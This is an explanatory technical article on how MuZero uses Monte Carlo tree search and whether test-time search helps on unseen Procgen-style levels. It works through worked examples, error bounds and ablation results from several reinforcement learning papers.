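# Test-time search and generalization in MuZero-style agents: what ablations on unseen levels show

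## How MuZero uses search, and what an unseen level is

MuZero is a reinforcement learning algorithm from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and training adjusts the agent's neural networks so that later actions earn more. In model-based methods such as MuZero, the agent also learns a model, a network that predicts what follows from an action. The agent can then use the model to search (or plan), which means computing the likely outcomes of several action sequences before choosing one. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the algorithm. MuZero matched the superhuman program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

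In those experiments the agent trained and played on the same games. An agent that has trained on a few hundred mazes faces a harder task when it enters a new one. Its networks were fitted to the old mazes, so they make errors in the new one. They may favor a corridor that leads nowhere or assign a high value to a dead end. The agent can act at once on the network's first guess, or it can search first. Looking a few steps ahead may expose the dead end, but the search relies on the same networks, so it may instead repeat the error or add to it. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether search helps, and interpreting them requires knowing exactly where MuZero uses search.

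### The learned model

MuZero consists of three connected functions. The encoder $h$ turns past observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers that stands for the current situation; for Atari its input is the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior, which is a direct guess at which actions are good, and a value, which is an estimate of future discounted reward. With $\theta$ for the network weights and $k$ for the number of imagined steps:

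$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The agent can feed the output of $g$ back into $g$ to simulate any number of steps without acting in the real environment. AlphaZero instead needed a simulator with the true rules of the game to look ahead.

MuZero's training doesn't require the hidden state to look like the maze or to contain enough information to redraw it. The theory behind this choice is value equivalence. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they yield the same Bellman updates for every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in those sets. A Bellman update replaces $v(s)$ with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the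 next state, $\mathbb{E}[r(s,A)+\gamma v(S')]$. A model can therefore be wrong about the color of the walls and still be as good for planning as the real environment.

Grimm and colleagues list MuZero among the methods that apply this principle. They also prove that the class of equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only a perfect model remains. The definition requires equal updates in every state, including those in unseen levels, but training can only push toward equality in states the agent has visited, all of which lie in the training levels. The training objective itself is also imperfect. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, showed that the family of losses that includes MuZero's, in its usual form, does not always recover the correct model and value function.

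### One simulation, step by step

MuZero searches with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of predicted futures from the current hidden state. Each simulation adds one node, and the number of simulations per decision is the search budget. Each edge represents an action $a$ taken in a state $s$ and stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, a mean value $Q(s,a)$, a prior probability $P(s,a)$, and the predicted reward and next state.

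A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the algorithm walks down the tree and at each node takes the action that maximizes a score known as pUCT:

$$a^k = \arg\max_a \left[ \bar{Q}(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \left( c_1 + \log \frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2} \right) \right]$$

$\bar{Q}$ is the mean value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. The rest of the expression is an exploration bonus proportional to the policy prior. It shrinks as the search visits the action and grows as the search visits other actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$, which makes the logarithm negligible for small search budgets.

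The prior's weight in this formula matters a good deal on an unfamiliar level. Suppose the prior gives one exit at a junction 99% and the other 1%, and the favored exit keeps a rescaled value of 0.5 while the untried exit counts as 0. By the formula, the search first looks at the untried exit after about 1,600 simulations. MuZero used 50 simulations per decision in Atari and 800 in the board games, so if the prior is confidently wrong, a search of ordinary size may never examine the right action. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind study that tested MuZero's components separately, describes a partial remedy: the algorithm adds a small amount of random noise to the prior, only at the root, to encourage exploration.

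Selection ends when the walk reaches an action that has no node yet. In the expansion step that follows, the dynamics function computes the reward and hidden state for that action, the prediction function computes a prior and a value $v^l$ for the new state, and MuZero adds the new node to the tree at depth $l$. Each simulation calls each function at most once. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root, where it can query the environment. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned not to predict actions that never occurred in its training data.

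The last step is backup. For each node on the path the algorithm adds up the predicted rewards below it and finishes with the value of the new leaf, discounting by $\gamma$ per step:

$$G^k = r^{k+1} + \gamma\, r^{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\,l-k-1}\, r^{l} + \gamma^{\,l-k}\, v^l$$

It then folds $G^k$ into the running mean $Q$ of the edge it came through and raises that edge's visit count by one.

In a maze whose only reward is at the exit, an accurate model predicts zero reward until a simulation reaches the exit. Until then, the sum $G^k$ is just the discounted value estimate at the leaf. The discount has little effect, since five steps at MuZero's Atari setting of $\gamma = 0.997$ reduce the estimate by about 1.5%. A short search in a large maze therefore amounts to comparing the value function's estimates at nearby places.

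### From visit counts to actions and training targets

When the budget is spent, MuZero ranks the actions at the root by visit count. The search policy gives each action a probability in proportion to a power of its count,

$$\pi(a) \propto N(s^0,a)^{1/T}$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how sharply the policy favors the leader. Suppose 50 simulations split 30, 15 and 5 among three actions. At $T = 1$ the leading action has a probability of 60%; at $T = 0.25$ it has 94%. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered $T$ from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 over the course of training, so that the agent explored widely at first and less later. At evaluation a common choice is simply to take the most-visited action, as *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) does. The search also returns a value $\nu$, the average return over all its simulations.

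Training takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first observation, and unrolls the dynamics function along the actions that the agent really took, for $K = 5$ steps. At every step it compares three predictions with three targets:

$$\text{loss}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ L_{\text{reward}}^k + L_{\text{value}}^k + L_{\text{policy}}^k \right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Each $L^k$ measures how far a prediction $k$ steps ahead is from its target. The reward $r_t^k$ is compared with $u_{t+k}$, the value $v_t^k$ with $z_{t+k}$, and the prior $\mathbf{p}_t^k$ with $\pi_{t+k}$.

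The reward target $u$ is the reward that the environment actually paid. The policy target $\pi$ is the visit-count policy from the search at that moment of play, and fitting the prior to it makes the network's first guess resemble what the search concluded. The value target $z$ combines observed rewards with an estimate of the remainder:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

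In Atari, $n$ is 10, and the last term of the sum uses the search value $\nu$ from ten steps later. In board games, the target is the final result. The term $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ only keeps the weights small. No part of the loss compares a predicted hidden state with a real one, so the dynamics function learns solely from errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies. Training unrolls the model for five steps, but the search can go deeper.

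A better network improves the search, which produces better training targets. Reanalyse, a MuZero variant, reruns the search on old recorded play with the latest weights and trains on the new targets. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) extends Reanalyse to learning from stored data alone.

### Three uses of the same search

Hamrick and colleagues point out that MuZero puts the search to work in three separate places:

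- **Policy targets.** The visit counts tell the prior what to imitate. (Through $\nu$, the search also reaches the value target.)
- **Training data.** During training the agent acts on the result of the search, and this decides which states it visits and therefore what all of its networks learn about.
- **Acting at test time.** Once training is over and the weights are frozen, the agent can still search before every action.

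Only the last of these is test-time search. Using search to produce policy targets and collect data is training-time search, and its effects remain in the weights after search is switched off.

For this reason, a complete MuZero agent's score on new mazes is weak evidence of what test-time search contributes. Suppose the agent solves 70 of 100 unseen mazes with search on. Its prior alone might have solved the same 70, because it had already learned everything useful from search during training. The prior might instead have solved only 45, with search adding 25, or it might have solved 80, with search losing 10 because of bad value estimates.

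Comparing MuZero with a model-free agent, which learns no model and does no search, also can't show which use of search matters, because it removes them all at once. It also removes the learned model. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) note in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* that learning a model can help an agent even without search, because predicting the consequences of actions is an extra training task that can give the network a better internal representation of its surroundings. A gap between MuZero and a model-free baseline may therefore come from the representation, the training targets, the training data or the lookahead.

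Isolating test-time search takes one trained, frozen network and two runs on the same levels, one acting from the prior and one acting from the search. Isolating the training-time uses takes more compute because each variant needs its own training run, and each run ends with different networks. Hamrick and colleagues trained such variants and concluded that most of the benefit of search comes during training. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in Atari, where the fully trained prior played well without lookahead, and they suggested that it had internalized the benefits of search. Both results concern agents in environments they had trained on. Unseen levels could be different, since the prior has had no chance to learn anything about the particular maze in front of it.

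### Levels the agent has never met

Researchers use procedural generation to create many new levels, with a program building each level from random choices. A number called the seed fixes those choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. Researchers train agents on levels from a limited set of seeds and test them on levels from other seeds. A level outside the training set is called a held-out level.

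*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard test as zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no further training on the test levels and no data from them beforehand. Test-time search with a learned model is compatible with this rule because it changes no weights and starts from observations that any agent would receive while playing. An exact simulator of the test level gives the agent the true consequences of actions it has not yet tried, so scores from experiments that give MuZero a simulator are not zero-shot in Kirk and colleagues' sense. These experiments are still useful for diagnosis because they remove one source of error.

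The survey also distinguishes two degrees of novelty. Test levels may be new but come from the same generator as the training levels. They may also be out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different source, such as hand-made mazes after training on generated ones. A result for one kind does not necessarily hold for the other.

Anand and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generalization. In procedural generalization, the layout and graphics vary from level to level but the underlying logic stays fixed (walls remain impassable, coins remain worth collecting). In task generalization, the reward itself changes. The new maze in the opening example is a case of procedural generalization, which is the easier of the two for a learned model because the rules it has to predict are the ones it was trained on.

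Researchers often report the generalization gap, which is the average return on training levels minus the average return on test levels. Kirk and colleagues recommend using performance on the test levels as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, because an agent that acts at random or performs equally poorly on all levels will have a gap of about zero.

### Procgen and its scores

The most widely used test bed of this kind is Procgen, a set of 16 small video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In every game, the agent sees a 64×64-pixel color image and chooses among 15 actions, and the seed determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Two of the games are ordinary mazes. In Maze, a mouse looks for one piece of cheese in mazes from 3×3 to 25×25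 cells. In Heist, the player collects colored keys and opens the matching locks to reach a gem.

Each game has an easy and a hard setting, which draw on different distributions of levels. The experimenter chooses the number of training levels, and Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 for the hard setting and 200 for the easy one. The easy setting needs roughly an eighth of the computing power. They test on the full distribution, which includes the training levels, but there are so many levels that repeats hardly matter. Other experimenters exclude the training levels from the test. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests from level 200 upward. The model-free agents in the original Procgen paper overfitted badly to small training sets, and in some games they needed as many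 as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

Two features of Procgen limit what it can show about planning. First, its designers intended it to stress visual recognition and motor control, and they write that success depends mainly on identifying the important objects and responding with the right low-level movements. Lookahead may therefore help little outside a few games. Second, a new seed changes the layout and the artwork together, so a failure on a new level could begin in the encoder, the dynamics function, the prior or the value function, and the score alone does not show which. Kirk and colleagues make a related argument that all purely procedural benchmarks limit the precision of research.

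To average over games with different scoring, Cobbe and colleagues rescale the return $R$ in each game:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

The appendix to the Procgen paper defines $R_{\min}$ as the score of a policy trained with its observations masked out, which marks what is trivially achievable. Anand and colleagues instead describe it as the lowest possible score. The constants for the two maze games follow, with the normalized score of an agent that never earns any reward.

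| Game and setting | $R_{\min}$ | $R_{\max}$ | Normalized score at a return of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, hard | 4 | 10 | −0.67 |
| Maze, easy | 5 | 10 | −1.00 |
| Heist, hard | 2 | 10 | −0.25 |
| Heist, easy | 3.5 | 10 | −0.54 |

The cheese is the only reward in Maze, so a return of 4 out of 10 means that the blind agent finds it in about 40% of hard levels, presumably mostly the smaller ones. A normalized score of 0.5 then corresponds to solving about 70% of the mazes. Random play can score below zero on this scale. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports scores for a uniformly random policy in eight of the games on the easy setting. On test levels, seven of the scores are at or just below zero, and the score for CoinRun, a platform game, is −0.34. In a single mean over all 16 games, Maze and Heist together have an eighth of the weight.

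In the same 2026 paper, the trained policies did not search, but their scores varied considerably with the rule for turning action probabilities into an action. In the runs with the smaller training budget, the mean test score was 0.19 when the agent sampled from its probabilities and 0.05 when it always took the most probable action. In Heist, the scores were −0.10 with sampling and −0.47 with the most probable action. In FruitBot, a scrolling collection game, always taking the most probable action did better, scoring 0.81 against 0.72 for sampling. If an experimenter samples from MuZero's prior when testing without search, but takes the most-visited action when testing with it, part of any difference in score may be due to the action rule rather than the search.

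## When looking ahead corrects a wrong value estimate, and when it makes it worse

Suppose an agent comes to a fork in a maze it has never seen. In the left corridor, the third step earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The right corridor is a dead end with no reward. The agent can't turn back in either corridor, so once it reaches the dead end, it stays there. With a discount of 0.9, the true return is $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$ for going left and 0 for going right. The value function was trained on other mazes and is wrong about this one, assigning 0.2 to every state on the left and 0.6 to every state on the right.

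The simplest search to analyze is a full-width lookahead, which computes every action sequence of length $H$. It scores a sequence by its predicted rewards plus the value estimate where the sequence stops:

$$\text{score} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H + \gamma^H v(s_H)$$

Each first action then receives the score of its best sequence. (MuZero averages over simulations instead, which matters later.)

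| Search | Left | Right | The agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, true model | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | right |
| Three steps, true model | 0.81 | 0.729 × 0.6 = 0.44 | left |
| Three steps, true model, goal six steps away | 0.729 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.44 | right |
| Three steps, learned model with a false reward in the dead end | 0.81 | 0.90 | right |

In the second row, a three-step search is enough because it reaches the real reward, which replaces the bad estimate. The value function is as wrong as before, and a two-step search would still have failed, by 0.16 to 0.49.

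In the third row the left corridor is worth 0.59, but the search stops halfway along it. Discounting shrinks both leaf estimates by the same factor, so extra depth can't change their order until the search reaches a reward. At six steps it reaches one, and the left corridor has the higher value, 0.59 to 0.32.

This all-or-nothing pattern depends on the value function being equally wrong along the whole corridor. A real network's errors vary from state to state, and its estimates might be accurate three steps from an exit but not six. If the estimate halfway along the long corridor were the correct 0.81, left would score 0.59 and the agent would choose it, even though the search had not reached the goal. Search can therefore help before it reaches any reward if it moves the comparison to states where the network's estimates are more accurate, but it does harm if they are less accurate there.

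In the last row, the learned model wrongly predicts that the second step into the dead end reaches a goal. That sequence scores 0.9 and beats the true route because the false reward is one step closer than the real one. Even with correct values, a three-step search with this model would choose the dead end, while a one-step choice would correctly send the agent left, by 0.81 to 0.

### A small budget and a confident prior

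A full-width search at least looks down both corridors. MuZero's search may not, because the pUCT rule sends simulations mostly where the policy prior is high. Give the right corridor a prior of 98% and the left 2%, and let the model be exact. To keep the arithmetic short, each corridor state has one way forward, so every new simulation in a corridor looks one step deeper than the last. The returns already lie between 0 and 1, so the example skips the rescaling of values. Suppose the first simulation goes right. As long as left remains untried, the two scores after $N$ simulations are

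$$\text{right} = Q + 0.98 \times 1.25\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N}, \qquad \text{left} = 0.02 \times 1.25\,\sqrt{N}$$

| Simulations so far | Mean value $Q$ of right | Score of right | Score of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 1.153 | 0.025 |
| 9 | 0.368 | 0.735 | 0.075 |
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.436 | 0.125 |
| 49 | 0.110 | 0.281 | 0.175 |
| 74 | 0.073 | 0.213 | 0.215 |

The search first goes left on its 75th simulation. With the 50 simulations MuZero uses for Atari, it would end before entering the corridor that holds the reward. It finds the reward on the 77th simulation, but MuZero ranks actions by visit count and right already has 74 visits, so left doesn't take the lead until simulation 149. With an even prior, the same search reaches the reward on its eighth simulation.

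A search can also miss the only good path when its networks are perfect. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a chain of states in which one action moves forward and every other action leads to a trap with no reward. Their search samples $m$ sequences of $n$ actions uniformly from $A$ possible actions and picks the best. It finds a sequence with any value at all with probability

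$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

If 1,000 sequences are sampled uniformly with 10 actions available at each step, the probability that at least one follows the chain is about 0.63 at a depth of three and about $10^{-7}$ at a depth of ten. An agent that followed the exact value function would never leave the chain. MuZero's search is guided by a prior, and a good prior would lead it straight down the chain, while a bad one could make it less likely than uniform sampling to find the chain.

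### A bound that separates the errors

With an exact value function, a single step of lookahead already yields an optimal policy, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out. With approximate values, larger trees usually do better in practice, but nothing guarantees it. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, prove a limit on how much an $H$-step lookahead can lose when its parts are imperfect. They allow for three errors:

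- $\epsilon_v$ is the largest gap between the estimated and the optimal value in any state.
- $\epsilon_m$ bounds the model's error in predicting the next state, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any event).
- $\epsilon_p$ is how far the search falls short of the best action sequence available under its own model.

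For rewards up to $R_{\max}$ and values up to $V_{\max}$, the expected return of the lookahead policy falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\gamma^H \epsilon_v + M_H\,\epsilon_m + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2}\right]$$

$$M_H = V_{\max}\,H\gamma^H + R_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t$$

The value error is multiplied by $\gamma^H$, so it matters less as the search gets deeper. The model error at step $t$ is multiplied by $t$, because a prediction $t$ steps ahead depends on $t$ earlier predictions. The search error $\epsilon_p$ covers failures like the one with the confident prior, where the model and budget were adequate in principle but the search explored the wrong part of the tree. The multipliers below assume a discount of 0.9 and rewards and values of at most 1.

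| Depth $H$ | Multiplier of $\epsilon_v$ | Multiplier of $\epsilon_m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 35 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 58 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 84 |

An agent that looks one step ahead with the true dynamics loses at most $2\gamma\epsilon_v/(1-\gamma)$, which is 18 times the value error $\epsilon_v$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. Even if a three-step search with a learned model always finds the best sequence, its bound is tighter than that only if the model error $\epsilon_m$ is below about $0.36\,\epsilon_v$. For a six-step search, the threshold is about $0.27\,\epsilon_v$.

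Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when the value function's error dominates the model's error. They expect this when data are scarce, and lookahead greatly improved sample efficiency in their simulated robot tasks. On an unseen maze, both networks face unfamiliar input, so it is unclear whether the value function's error still dominates. The model may generalize better, because walking into a wall has the same result in every maze, while the value of a cell depends on the layout of the whole maze.

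The discount of 0.9 also makes long searches look better than they would with less discounting. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) includes a lemma showing that, in undiscounted episodes of $H$ steps, a one-step model error of $\epsilon_P$ can shift the value of a fixed policy by up to $\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\epsilon_P$. This bound is $45\epsilon_P$ for ten steps and $190\epsilon_P$ for twenty. MuZero's Atari discount is 0.997, which is much closer to the undiscounted case than to the fork's 0.9.

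The bound is more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. In the fork, the state next to the goal has a true value of 1 and an estimate of 0.2, so $\epsilon_v$ is 0.8 and the three-step bound permits a loss of 4.3, although no policy in that maze can lose more than 0.81. The model term also suits MuZero poorly, because a value-equivalent model can have a large $\epsilon_m$ and still work well for planning.

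### Why the maximum favors overestimated branches

The bound treats the value error as fixed, but a search that picks the branch with the highest estimate tends to pick overestimates. Suppose two branches have the same true value, and the estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. Each estimate is correct on average, but the larger of the two is too high three times out of four, and its average error is +0.1. With eight branches, the average error of the largest estimate is almost +0.2. A full-width search of depth $d$ with $A$ actions compares $A^d$ leaves, so each extra level gives it more chances to find an overestimate.

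If every branch had equally noisy estimates, the inflation would be much the same for every first action and would do little harm. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, show what happens when it isn't. A trained agent has mostly seen the states that follow from its own choices, so its value estimates there have a small spread $\sigma_o$. Its estimates after other actions have a larger spread $\sigma_e$. The maximum over the unfamiliar leaves then receives a larger upward push. When there are many leaves, the difference is approximately

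$$\sqrt{2\log A}\,\left(\sigma_e\sqrt{d} - \sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\right) - \frac{\sigma_e-\sigma_o}{2}$$

and it enters the score with a discount of $\gamma^d$. Take four actions, a depth of three, a discount of 0.9, and spreads of 0.1 and 0.2. The unfamiliar actions gain about 0.21 from noise alone. A familiar action whose true advantage is smaller than that will, on average, look worse than its rivals.

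The derivation assumes normally distributed, zero-mean errors and rewards inside the tree that don't distinguish good branches from bad. This is a bad case, but Hallak and colleagues also found the pattern in practice. They took Atari agents trained with Rainbow, a model-free algorithm that learns action values, and added a search with the exact game emulator, so model error cannot explain the results. In one frame of Breakout, the ball is falling and the paddle should move left. The agent chooses left when it uses its values directly. With a one-step search it chooses right, because training rarely visited the states that follow from going right, and the network's estimates there are too high. Across 200 episodes, the Bellman error (the inconsistency in the values that training minimizes) was 1.5 times lower in Breakout for actions the agent preferred than for the others, and two times lower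 in Frostbite. The agent and its one-step search agreed on the action in 18% of Breakout states and 1.96% of Frostbite states.

In the maze fork, by contrast, all the estimates in the right corridor are too high by the same 0.6, so neither taking the maximum nor averaging changes the error. MuZero's averaging does reduce the effect of a single inflated leaf, which counts as only one of many simulations. This protection is partial because pUCT sends more simulations to a branch that looks good, which moves the average toward that branch's estimates.

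Overestimation can also arise during training. Chang and colleagues added a three-step search to MR.Q, an algorithm that learns a model only to improve its internal representation and normally acts without search. Its mean score on the Gym control tasks fell from 1.46 to 0.67, on a scale where a standard model-free agent scores 1. On the DeepMind Control Suite it fell from 0.84 to 0.65, although on humanoid tasks with hands it rose from 0.31 to 0.38. MR.Q's model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, a similar algorithm that usually benefits from the same search. Chang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between the search, which chooses the actions that go into the training data, and the value function, which learns to evaluate the actions of a separate policy network. The value function therefore has to extrapolate to actions that are rare in the data.

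They make the value estimates pessimistic by training ten value functions and using the lowest estimate, both in the training targets and at the end of each searched sequence. This lowers the estimate where the ten disagree, which tends to be in unfamiliar states. With this and a few smaller changes, the searching agent scored 1.54 on Gym and 0.58 on the humanoid tasks with hands. Using the mean in the search, but still the minimum in training, lowered the scores by 0.33 on Gym and 0.19 on those humanoid tasks. All of these results come from tasks the agents had trained on, where value estimates should be most accurate.

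### Planning at decision time or in the background

An agent can also use its model for background planning, in which it trains its value function on simulated experience and then acts by consulting that function, without searching. In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model forward from its current state to choose one action, then starts again at the next state. Hamrick and colleagues describe hybrids of the two, and MuZero is one, since it searches before acting and also trains on the search results. Test-time search is always decision-time planning, which can also take place during training.

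Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, ask which of the two earns more. The first version of their paper compares two policies built from the same starting policy. The decision-time policy improves on it by one step inside the model. The background policy is the result of planning to convergence, so it is optimal inside the model and scores at least as well there as the decision-time policy. Whether it also does better in the real environment depends on the kind of model:

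- If the model reverses the real ranking of the two policies (a "PCM" in the paper's shorthand), the decision-time policy does at least as well in reality.
- If the model preserves the ranking (a "PRM"), the background policy does at least as well.
- If each planner has its own model, and the best policy in the background planner's model is the worst possible one in reality (a "PNM"), decision-time planning does at least as well.
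- If the best policy in the background planner's model is also the best in reality (a "PXM"), background planning does at least as well.

In the last two cases, the decision-time planner's model may either reverse rankings or preserve them. The fork's faulty model reverses one, since it ranks "go right" above "go left". Planning more thoroughly in such a model makes an agent favor the wrong action more strongly. However, the propositions follow almost directly from the definitions, and they can't be used to tell in advance which kind of model a network has learned.

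Alver and Precup's August 2024 revision of the paper centers on a simpler condition: a model is value equivalent if every policy that is optimal in it is also optimal in the real environment. Once a decision-time planner and a background planner both have such a model, their final policies perform equally well. The experiments with lookup tables support this. With neural networks, Alver and Precup expected decision-time planning to do as well or better, for two reasons. Early in training, a background planner trains its value function on the output of a poor model, which can do lasting damage. And when an agent meets a new task with frozen weights, a decision-time planner can still improve on its learned policy, while a background planner has no further way to use its model.

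The experiment uses two agents from *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which share network designs but plan differently. The decision-time agent searches with a budget of five model steps per action and trains its value function only on real experience. The background agent adds as many simulated transitions as real ones to each training batch. The task is to cross a small grid without stepping on lava, and a program generates a new lava layout for every episode. In training, each eligible cell holds lava with probability 0.35. The test grids are rotated by 90 degrees, so the agent crosses between top and bottom instead of left and right, and their lava probabilities range from 0.25 to 0.45.

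Over 25 runs, the decision-time agent did better than the background agent on the training distribution and significantly better at every test difficulty. Alver and Precup report these results as learning curves, not a table of scores. In a second experiment, both agents kept training after the switch to rotated grids with a lava probability of 0.35, and the decision-time agent again did better. On four other grid tasks without transfer, it matched or beat the background agent.

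These results support decision-time planning as a whole more than they support test-time search. The background agent was already worse on the training grids, so part of the gap at test time may come from its weaker value function. Zhao and colleagues also gave a background agent the true environment model, which removes the harm from bad simulated data. This agent learned the training grids quickly, but on the turned grids it showed no significant gain over a model-free agent. Bad simulated data can therefore explain the poor training scores, but not the whole failure to transfer. The remaining possible explanations are the lack of search at test time and the fact that background planning improves values only around states the agent has already seen.

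In the lava grids, a wrong value function also misdirected the search, much as the prior did in the fork. Zhao and colleagues normally use the value function to choose which branch to expand next. On the turned grids, at a lava probability of 0.35, agents that expanded branches at random did significantly better over 20 runs than agents that used the value function. The first version of Alver and Precup's experiments accordingly used value-guided search in training and random search at test. Neither agent has a policy prior or uses MCTS, so the size of the effect may not carry over to MuZero.

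## Removing search from training and from testing separately

The two lava-grid agents planned differently both in training and at test time, so either stage could have caused the gap between them. An older experiment on MuZero itself separates the effects of the two stages. In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues built five variants of the agent that use search in different places and compared them on eight tasks, with ten random seeds per task. They presented the work at ICLR in 2021.

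### Five variants of one agent

Every variant computes its policy targets with MCTS, but two of them search only one step below the root. The variants also differ in whether the agent chooses actions with a full search or samples them from the policy prior.

| Variant | Tree behind the training targets | Actions during training | Actions at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one step | prior | prior | 46.7% |
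| Learn | full depth | prior | prior | 68.5% |
| Data | one step | search | prior | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | full depth | search | prior | 90.3% |
| Learn+Data+Eval | full depth | search | search | 100% |

Learn+Data+Eval is ordinary MuZero. Its score in each task defines 100%, and the score of an untrained network defines 0%.

Learn+Data and full MuZero train the same way, so the last 9.7 points come from how the agent acts at test time. Learn and Learn+Data differ only in how the agent chooses actions during training, and using search to choose them adds 21.8 points. Data and Learn+Data differ only in the depth of the search tree used to compute the training targets, and using the full tree adds 23.6 points.

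Comparisons with One-Step are harder to interpret. Hamrick and colleagues trained its model to predict one step ahead and the other four models to predict five, so moving from One-Step to Learn or Data changes how the model is trained as well as how search is used. One-Step also still looks one step ahead when it computes targets. It therefore resembles an agent that learns action values, and its 46.7% is not the score of an agent trained without any lookahead.

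A statistical analysis of all 400 runs found that each of the three uses of search had a significant effect. It detected no interaction between the two training-time uses, so their benefits are roughly additive.

The design does not include an agent that trains without search and then searches at test time. The 9.7 points therefore measure what test-time search adds to a prior that has already learned from search on the same task. A weaker prior leaves more mistakes to correct but also guides the search less well, so the gain for an agent trained without search could be larger or smaller. This matters for unseen levels, where the prior is usually weaker.

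### Scores by task

Three of the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which the agent controls a simulated body. In Acrobot it has to swing up a double pendulum and balance it, and it is rewarded only near the upright position. In Cheetah it has to run, and in Humanoid it has to stand up. Two tasks are Atari games: Hero, in which a character clears a way through a mine to rescue trapped miners, and Ms. Pacman. Minipacman is a small maze game modeled on Ms. Pacman. In Sokoban the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The last task is Go on a 9×9 board against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level. The search budget was 10 simulations per decision in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks.

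The percentages below use the same scale as before. The two columns on the right give the original scores, which are the share of puzzles solved for Sokoban and the share of games won for Go.

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data | Score without test-time search | Score of full MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% | 203 | 620 |
| Cheetah | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% | 840 | 886 |
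| Humanoid | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% | 692 | 788 |
| Hero | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% | 29,970 | 29,917 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% | 41,960 | 45,347 |
| Minipacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% | 300 | 310 |
| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Performance drops much more in two environments than the median of 90.3% indicates. Without test-time search, the Acrobot agent keeps only a third of its score, and the Go agent goes from winning most of its games against Pachi to losing most of them. The mean of the Learn+Data column is 81%, so by that measure test-time search contributes 19 points, about twice the 9.7 points implied by the median.

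Sokoban's 88.1% also makes the loss from removing search look smaller than it is. The prior alone fails on 15% of the puzzles, five times the 3% that full MuZero fails on.

Hero's result of 100.3% is a tie. Individual seeds scored from about 14,000 to 37,000 points without search and from 16,000 to 37,000 with it, so the experiment could not have detected a small effect in either direction.

The effects of the two training-time uses of search add up on average, but in some tasks one use cannot replace the other. In Sokoban, an agent with one-step targets learned nothing, no matter how good the data that search collected for it. In Acrobot, an agent with full-depth targets learned nothing when it collected data by sampling actions from the prior.

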